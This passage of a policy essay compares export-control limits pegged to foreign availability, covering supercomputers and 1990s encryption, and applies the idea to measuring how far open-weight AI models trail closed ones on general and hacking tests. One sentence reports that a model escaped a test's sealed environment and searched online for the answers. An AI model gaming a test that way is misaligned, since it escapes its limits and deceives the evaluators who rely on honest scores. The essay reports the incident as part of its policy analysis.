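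When L passes 7,000, controls can no longer restrict the first group of applications, and the upper bound moves up to the second group. Control of an application ends when L passes the performance that application needs. The whole system fails when no important application needs more than L, or when L gets so close to the performance of the fastest computers on sale that no limit can be set between them.

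The controls tend to cover fewer existing applications over time, because L rises as ordinary computers improve and programmers find methods that need less computing power. Goodman and colleagues didn't expect the list of covered applications to disappear, because new applications that need more power can be added. But by 1995, many applications no longer required a controllable computer. Buyers could freely get enough computing power to design a nuclear weapon that would explode, and clusters of uncontrollable machines could handle about two thirds of the weapons research programmes in the study to an adequate standard.

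In these terms, a pegged rule has a lower bound but no upper one. The baseline corresponds to L, and with no margin the rule restricts everything above it, whether or not the extra capability makes any new danger possible. Goodman and colleagues listed that as one option, "control what can be controlled". Another was to set the limit just below the next important application. An AI regulator could do something similar by choosing a margin that reaches almost to the next dangerous capability, so that a model slightly better than the open ones would stay unrestricted if it posed no new danger. The regulator would need a list of dangerous capabilities and a rough estimate of how good a model has to be for each, which takes much more work than finding the best open model.

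Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find an extremely important application that a hostile country would really pursue and that needed a computer the government could still control.

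### What the auditors found

GAO's 1998 report found no empirical evidence for the 1995 study's central claim that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable. The number of units at which a computer model became hard to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues said the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable but never estimated it. They also looked only at how the United States used fast computers, because the government had little data on other countries.

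GAO then checked foreign availability itself. American subsidiaries dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two reported no sales to tier 3 countries. Of the two European manufacturers, only the German one had sold to those countries. GAO concluded that Russia, China and the other tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

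This may be consistent with the study, because Goodman and colleagues included American computers that reached hostile countries through resale and smuggling, while GAO counted what foreign companies were willing and allowed to sell. But the case for the higher limits then depended mostly on resale and smuggling of American computers, which nobody had measured. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

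The January 2002 increase was even less well supported. The 1998 act required the President to tell Congress to what extent computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the administration predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and that it named ten manufacturers.

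GAO contacted all ten in the spring. Only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase in an August 2001 letter. Commerce officials said they had not run a foreign-availability study because the industry had made its case informally.

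Commerce replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted some shortcomings but argued that the limit was obsolete in any case, because countries could link cheaper computers together. GAO had made the same argument in late 2000, in another of its *Export Controls* reports. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, and people had built clusters of uncontrolled machines that reached 70,000. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single fast computer. Goodman and colleagues had already warned that MTOPS gave equal ratings to systems that could be very different in practice.

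The government dropped MTOPS in 2006. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula couldn't properly distinguish computers built with cheap, common processors from the specialized machines that mattered more for security. The government also set a new limit using the new measure, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for it again fell short of the 1998 law.

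These changes show that a government can cite availability as its reason for raising a limit without checking what is available. Raising the limits may still have been right, since computers did become much faster and cheaper, and a limit of 195 MTOPS would soon have covered ordinary office machines. The 1989 and 2015 findings had much better evidence, though each concerned a single class of product.

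### Advanced chips since 2022

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would now try to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. He said it had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors.

A sliding scale keeps export limits some distance behind the best American products, whereas a foreign-availability test bases them only on what other countries can supply. The new policy rejected both for these chips. Three weeks after the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls with fixed performance levels, so China could fall further behind the best American chips with each new generation. BIS later said it aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance.

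Arguments about availability returned under President Trump. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argued that Huawei was catching up, and that a ban would give it the Chinese market.

The H200 would have had trouble passing the test in part 768. It was more powerful than the best chips Huawei was selling at the time, so it was doubtful that Huawei's were of comparable quality. Quantity was also a problem, since Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The decision looks more like a return to the sliding scale, because Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and let China buy chips from the previous generation. The argument for the sale rested partly on what Chinese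 firms could make, but that didn't determine which chips China could buy.

### Where weights differ from hardware

The criterion of sufficient quantity matters so much for hardware because every additional user of a computer or an etching tool needs another machine to be built. BIS therefore asks about production figures and spare factory capacity. A foreign company might make an excellent chip and still be unable to supply a tenth of the demand. Model weights meet the criterion almost at once because a single upload can supply everyone, although controls on chips can limit how heavily people use the model.

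Goodman and colleagues could allow two years between a computer's launch and when it became uncontrollable, because it took that long for thousands of units to be sold and resold. An open-weight model is uncontrollable on the day of its release. The lower bound therefore jumps whenever a developer releases a better open-weight model, and a line reviewed once a year, as Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers, would usually be out of date.

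The presidential override also depends on foreign supply coming from factories, whose sales can be stopped. If Taiwan agreed to stop selling computers to the Soviet bloc, the supply would shrink and the American control would start to work again. Washington could try to persuade a Chinese laboratory not to publish its next model, but no agreement could recall the weights it had already published. The provision for restoring a control when foreign supply disappears would therefore hardly ever apply to weights.

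Availability is easier to check for open-weight models than for chip tools. BIS sent people to China to check on the etching tools, whereas a regulator can download an open-weight model and test it the same afternoon.

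## Encryption controls and freely available software

Encryption software is a closer parallel to open weights than computers or chip tools are, because anyone could copy it for almost nothing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption while people in other countries could already download a stronger program for free. Exporters complained that the controls mostly helped their foreign competitors. In 1996 President Clinton formally refused to let foreign availability determine the controls, but his administration dropped most of them in 2000.

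### The 40-bit limit and PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number to try. The U.S. government classed most encryption products as munitions but made it much easier to export those with 40-bit keys, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

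The 40-bit threshold was fixed and low. By 1996 someone had broken a 40-bit message in about a week with a single workstation. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machine 65,536 times as long, or more than 1,200 years.

In 1991 a Senate anti-crime bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" when the law authorizes it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, quotes the clause on its page *Senate Bill 266*. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann nevertheless took it as a warning. He was writing an encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and he later described racing to release it before publishing such software became illegal.

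Zimmermann released PGP on June 5. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that one friend posted it to Peacenet, a network open to political activists worldwide, and another posted it to a Usenet discussion group, marked "US only" at his request. The label couldn't stop anyone abroad from copying the program. A proposal to keep messages readable, which Congress had not passed, had hastened the spread of software that encrypted them.

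### Executive Order 13026

In November 1996, Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), which set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. Under the order, encryption exporters could not use the foreign-availability procedure that was open to exporters of most other goods on the Commerce list.

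The order plainly rejects the idea behind a pegged rule. Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He added that officials could not debate foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability when deciding on a licence or a particular product, but had no duty to act on it.

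The order doesn't explain how an American product could do harm when foreigners already had its equal. The National Research Council had given a plausible answer a few months earlier. Much intelligence work depended on searching huge volumes of unencrypted traffic for a few messages of interest. The controls made little difference to foreigners with important secrets, who would often avoid American encryption anyway. But if most ordinary traffic became encrypted, even weakly, the messages of interest would be much harder to find.

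Most people use whatever features come with their software. Someone who had never installed PGP would still send encrypted messages if a popular American e-mail program encrypted them automatically. This is a serious objection to the argument from availability, which assumes that people who want a capability will go and get it. The objection applies most strongly to worries about what millions of people do by default, and less to worries about a few determined people.

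The argument from secrecy is harder to accept. Thirteen of the Council committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably well without classified material. Anyone could confirm that a foreign program existed by buying it. But it was probably a real secret whether American spies could read its messages, and officials might have had to reveal that to prove that a foreign product was weaker than it looked.

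Under a policy of late 1996, the government raised the limit in exchange for key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key. Companies could export encryption of any strength after a one-time review if it included key recovery. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without it, on conditions meant to encourage the development of key recovery.

### A limit that rises with technology

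The Council's committee had recommended easy export for products as strong as the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it believed met most businesses' needs, and said that this level "should be adjusted upward periodically as technology evolves". According to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*, the Clinton administration did not welcome even the initial increase to 56 bits.

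The committee would have tied its limit to commercial need rather than to availability, which would have set it far higher from the start, since a later version of PGP used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. The committee worried about losing foreign customers to stronger products, but it also wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. To export easily, companies would have had to give the government full technical details of their products under a promise of confidentiality.

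A fixed limit in bits allows less protection as computers get faster. The committee assumed that computers doubled in speed every 18 months, which would make a search through all the keys about 1,000 times easier every 15 years. To keep the same protection, users would need one more bit every 18 months, or about seven more per decade. The committee still expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another ten years, because only the best-funded and most motivated organizations could search for its keys.

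That forecast held for two years. In July 1998 EFF won a public code-breaking contest with a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. EFF had built the machine in less than a year for under $250,000. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another DES key in just under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

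The 1998 machine tested about 88 billion keys a second. It had some luck, because it found the right key after trying only a quarter of them. The following table gives the time it would have needed to try every key:

| Key length | Place in the policy | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | The limit for easy export in the early 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | The level the Council's committee recommended in 1996 | 9.5 days |
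| 64 bits | The limit for mass-market products under a 1998 international agreement | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | The cipher in later versions of PGP | about 10^20 years |

### Counting the foreign products

In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues tried to establish how much encryption foreigners could already buy. Their survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

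Hoffman and colleagues asked mailing lists for information and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, based on products team members had bought or downloaded over the years, but they describe no systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. In an earlier study, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had warned that some foreign products were less secure than labeled, and that customers had no way to tell.

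The survey counted products and gives much less information on how many people used them. Its best evidence that customers were switching comes from individual companies. The German firm Brokat started in 1994 by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American browsers. By 1998, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee cited in the survey. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a program that worked alongside American browsers limited to 40-bit encryption and sent their traffic through 128-bit encryption instead, so a bank's customers could get stronger encryption without changing browsers.

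That same year, Congress considered a bill, the PROTECT Act, that would have tied export limits to the availability of foreign products. At a Senate hearing, a supporter said it would allow immediate exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products had the same strength. In effect, the strongest foreign product would have set the limit for U.S. exports. Since some foreign products appeared to use 448-bit keys, this would have ended almost every limit on key length at once. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on it.

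### Source code as speech

The government also had to defend the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it as a scientific paper and as source code, which people can read and a computer can translate into a form it can run. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995.

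The Commerce Department took over the controls while the case was under way and kept them unusually strict. Its rules generally let people export software that was already public, but not encryption software. An American could send a printed book of encryption code abroad but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk or post it online. EFF therefore published the design of its DES machine only on paper.

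In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). The majority compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. The rules required a licence before publication, and officials could delay a decision indefinitely or refuse a licence on grounds as vague as "national security and foreign policy interests". Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. The dissenting judge argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to run it and have no interest in any ideas it expresses.

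The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The majority said that much software is not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the translated form that a computer runs. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the case went back to the trial court. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that the judge dismissed the case after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several provisions. No court decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

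A second case produced an opinion that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption source code on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. To restrict the code, the government must prove that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the loosened rules.

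That test could make foreign availability matter again, because a government would struggle to prove that suppressing one program directly reduces harm if an equally good program is on a foreign website. Clinton's order had tried to keep courts from considering foreign availability.

### The rules since 2000

The administration announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS) *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. Companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses in almost every country after a technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. The bureau judged whether a product was retail partly by its sales volume and how the company distributed it. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea remained.

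Free public source code no longer needed a review. Its author only had to e-mail the bureau the web address, or send a copy, by the time of publication. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Foreign companies could build the code into their own products without U.S. government permission.

How much availability contributed to the change is unclear. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 survey arguably contributed. But the announcement came four months after Bernstein's victory and about a year after EFF broke DES, while software companies were lobbying for relief. The government also kept the powers it cared about most, to examine products before sale and to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. In October 2000 it stopped treating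 government customers in the European Union and eight other countries differently from other customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has simplified the system since then, partly through *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), which changed the rules for mass-market products. Companies can now export most mass-market encryption without a licence, and many classify their products themselves. Published source code is generally outside the controls. Since 2021, developers have had to notify the government about it only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

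### The cost of export-grade encryption

Because of the export limits, American companies in the 1990s shipped weaker versions of their software abroad, and web encryption standards included weak "export-grade" options so that those versions could connect. The options were no longer needed after 2000, but many browsers and servers kept supporting them, which left a security flaw in the internet.

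In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that used these leftovers. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. An attacker who intercepted the connection could alter those opening messages so that both sides used a 512-bit export-grade key, then break the key and read or change the traffic. FREAK attacked RSA key exchange, and Logjam attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both methods need much longer keys than DES does for the same protection, and the Council's committee had recommended about 1,024 bits in 1996.

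The export limits were never meant to affect Americans visiting American websites, but the attacks could work on them too. The attacks required only that the visitor's and the website's software still accepted weak encryption, even if neither preferred it. Officials who weighed the controls in the 1990s could count lost sales and lost intelligence, but nobody could have quantified this harm.

### What carries over to AI models

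The ease of copying carries over almost entirely, although PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer and the largest models don't.

The speech cases matter most for a release cap, which would make developers get permission to publish. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether even object code is protected. Researchers study and modify published weights, though, which would help a developer's case. A cap with a measurable limit, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would avoid the faults the court found in the encryption rules. A pegged exemption raises fewer of these problems, since closed developers don't want to publish their weights.

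The weakest point in the comparison between encryption and AI models is that encryption is mainly defensive. When the government allowed stronger products to be exported, spies lost some access, but banks, hospitals and ordinary users became safer. FREAK and Logjam were damaging because the controls had weakened a defence. A more capable AI model may help a defender find a flaw in a program or help an attacker exploit it. The good results of relaxing encryption controls are therefore poor evidence that lifting restrictions on AI models would go as well.

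Officials could also use key length to measure the strength of encryption. This measure did not account for badly written software or weak ciphers, but with a sound cipher anyone could calculate how much work it would take to break a given key. AI regulators have no comparable number for a model's ability to help with hacking or biology. Encryption also has a practical ceiling, because nobody can search through all 128-bit keys and longer keys add little security. Once programs at that level were free, there was little left to gain from limiting key length. Models have no known ceiling of this kind, so new capabilities above the baseline may keep appearing.

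A mistake with a closed model is also easier to correct than one with exported encryption software. An exported encryption program ran on the customer's own computer and was as hard to recall as PGP. If officials exempt a closed model too early, they can still order its developer to restrict it, provided the developer has kept the weights to itself.

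## Finding the best open model and measuring the gap

To apply a rule pegged to the best open-weight model, a regulator has to decide which models count as open, then test the serious candidates in the same way as the closed model. Competent testers make these choices differently, and their recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from two to seven months. Limits on encryption exports were simpler to apply because officials could count the bits in a key.

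### What counts as freely available

The argument from availability is about what a person with bad intentions can get. For this argument, a freely available model is best defined as one whose weights anyone can obtain without the developer's approval and run on their own or rented computers.

Licences matter little under this definition. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Hardly any strong model would count as open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A criminal doesn't need that information and will ignore a licence that forbids hacking. A model with a restrictive licence therefore still belongs in the baseline, unless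 its developer vets everyone who wants a copy.

Weights can leak even when a developer vets who receives them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. The EU code's phrase "publicly available for download" arguably covers a leaked model, but the Diffusion rule's word "published" fits it poorly. The argument from availability supports counting a leaked model once copies circulate widely, but not while only one gang has a copy. If leaked models counted and the rule had no margin, a closed model whose weights leaked would be exempt, because it could not exceed a baseline that included itself. That exemption makes sense for a duty to guard the weights but not for a duty to monitor users.

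Size is a harder problem. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so a baseline limited to such models could be up to a year behind the best closed model, instead of a few months. Hosting companies rent out the big models cheaply, so a baseline that includes them is the right one for competent groups. For a rule aimed mainly at amateurs, the small-model baseline is easier to justify.

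Developers also announce open models before anyone can download them. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it published them. KrASIA reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks. Until the developer uploads the weights, it can still change the model or decide not to release it, so the model is effectively closed for this comparison. Mozilla lists such models separately as "weights promised, not shipped", and AISI planned to wait for K3's weights before testing it on the same basis as other open models.

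The regulator also has to test the files that people can download. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Nobody outside the company can download that version, so its score should not affect the baseline.

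Others may improve an open model after its release. The developers' own gains from post-training, which is further training on particular skills after the main run, show how much others could achieve. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks on the in-house exploit test. Few outsiders have the budget for that much post-training, but anyone with the weights can do some of it.

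If someone trains an open model further and publishes the result, it counts like any other open model. If they keep it private, it doesn't count because it isn't available to everyone, though a well-funded attacker may then have a model well above the official baseline. The regulator could estimate this gap by training the open model further itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. That would give a better picture of the danger, but it would take time after every major release, and the baseline would depend partly on how good the regulator's engineers were.

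### Why training compute misleads

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it only measures the resources used to train a model, and the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A developer trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and two years later an open developer matches it with 10^25. Measured by training compute, the closed model is at nine times the open baseline, although the two are equally capable. The Diffusion rule risked the opposite error, since an efficient closed model could have escaped its restrictions even if it was stronger than every open model.

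Post-training adds another difficulty. A regulator who counted only the compute used in the main training run would have given GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same number. Counting all the training compute would separate them, but it wouldn't measure how well Z.ai had used the extra compute.

The number of parameters is also a poor basis for comparing models, because open developers have been training models on more and more data for their size. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters (the ones a model uses for each piece of text) had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Two models of equal size from different years may therefore differ greatly.

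### A general index or a test of one danger

A general index conveniently combines many tests into one number, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of its Intelligence Index, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index with 60 points and the best open models had 54, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 53 because the tests had changed, not because the model was worse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same company's Progress Index instead, because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

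A regulator has to bring in harder tests from time to time and run the older open and closed models on them again. SemiAnalysis recalls that in mid-2023 the state of the art meant doing well on four tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Once every serious model gets nearly everything right on such a test, the gap in scores disappears, even if the models differ in ability.

An index can also overstate how well open models do practical work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Six models and one attempt per task are not much evidence, but if the pattern is real, a baseline taken from an index is too high.

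Hacking tests are the obvious yardstick for a rule meant to limit hacking, but they disagree even about which open model is best. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, named GLM-5.3 the best open model in September. On Moonshot's in-house test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat K3.1 Pro by 85.7% to 81%. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a wider lead, with V4.1-Flash solving 21 of 100 simulated web targets and K3.1 Pro solving 12. But according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on long attacks against simulated networks. Hacking covers several skills, so a regulator's choice of test also determines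 which skill the restrictions are based on.

A more concrete approach is to test whether a model can do a specific kind of damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. A result like that is easier to interpret than an index score of 160, but it doesn't rank models, so a regulator would need many such tests to build a baseline.

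The safety organisation SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Biology is harder to measure because written tasks, though quick to run, only indirectly test what a novice could do in a laboratory. A study with real novices would be more convincing but could easily take longer than the interval between open releases.

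Testers in any subject have to decide whether to leave a closed model's safeguards on. Mozilla notes that the general-index scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from the deployed systems, which include fallbacks, so another model may have answered some of the questions. Safeguards can also make a strong model less useful than a weaker one. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the rule is meant to prevent theft, the test should run without safeguards, because a thief can remove them. If it is meant to prevent misuse through the developer's own service, the deployed system is the fairer comparison, provided the testers try as hard as a real attacker would to get past its refusals.

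### What changes a score

The computing power a model may use during a test can matter as much as the model itself. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours, then 10.5 hours after the testers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens.

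For models released since 2024, this measure has doubled every 5.7 months. An increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is 1.76 doublings, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. In the same work, the open model GLM-5 is only 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, so giving only the open model a larger budget could hide the whole gap. The ten-month estimate is probably too high, because repeating only the failures can raise a score but never lower it.

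Giving open and closed models the same token budget solves much of this. In its July comparison, AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison on 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. But attackers are limited by money rather than tokens. At the prices AISI used, $85 buys 100 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.5 or about 185 million of GLM-5.2.

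A model also does better when the surrounding software lets it run programs, keep notes and retry, and developers often design that software for their own models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. BB Arena ran V4.1-Flash at its "Max" reasoning setting and the leader, Claude Opus 5, at "High", so the one-target difference between them (22 for Opus 5, 21 for V4.1-Flash) is weak evidence of which is better at hacking.

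Developers can also train a model for a particular test, using similar questions or even leaked answers, which raises its score by more than its ability. A model may also look for the answers itself. Constantin reports that K3 came under scrutiny in August after it escaped a test's sealed environment and searched for the answers online. Keeping the questions private, as BB Arena does, prevents most training on them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

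### The jump of July 2026

The baseline can move abruptly, as it did when K3 launched. Before then, the best open model was probably GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and promised to release its weights at the end of the month. On Arena's general text ranking, K3 placed above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier, and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Under a pegged exemption that used this ranking with no margin, both closed models would have become unrestricted on the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights.

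Other measures show a smaller jump. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the gap fell from six to nine months, a disputed figure, to perhaps three to five. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The change was smaller still for hacking. According to Aspen Digital, AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. So releasing K3's weights would have lifted restrictions on the leading closed models under one rule, but might have lifted them only on some older models under another.

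### Three estimates of the gap

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap comes from matching models with similar results and comparing their release dates. On the short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attack on a corporate network, it performed like Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in one lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

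Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap is based on a version of its capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

Raschka's December 3 figure of about three months is for general ability. He takes an open model's score on the Progress Index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded it. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When K3.1 Pro reached that score, the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

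| Estimate | Ability tested | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking: short tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking: index of several tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 when the weights came out) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the different end dates they use. Epoch AI counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 had been out since about the end of August. The gap from April, when closed models first passed 160, to the end of August is between four and five months, which is within AISI's range. Raschka gives both figures for K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3, another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

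Both counts are useful. A pegged rule with no margin would have restricted a closed model at that level for 64 days. Someone who uses the best open model today is 93 days out of date. That second number grows by one every day until an open developer releases a better model, and then it drops.

The rest of the difference comes mostly from which ability was tested. K3.1 Pro allows a fairly clean comparison because testers measured both its general ability and its hacking. At release, it was about two months behind on general ability. It performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three of AISI's new simulated networks, which puts it four to five months behind on hacking. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training, which may explain some of the larger gap.

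Open models sometimes lag less on hacking than they do overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on hacking. Open models can also lag further on a particular skill than on a general index. In September, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at understanding the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

The choice of closed models also affects the result. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's cyber comparison includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. If a rule applies as soon as a closed model exists, the restriction starts before the model's launch and lasts longer than any of these estimates suggest.

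The gap is narrower than it was two years ago. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a gap of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on a general index. The trend over the past year is less clear. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate fell until July, and AISI said in December that it had since "broadly held".

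Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. It seems doubtful that open developers could keep up the faster pace after that, because they would no longer have a more advanced closed model to learn from.

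### One model, two results

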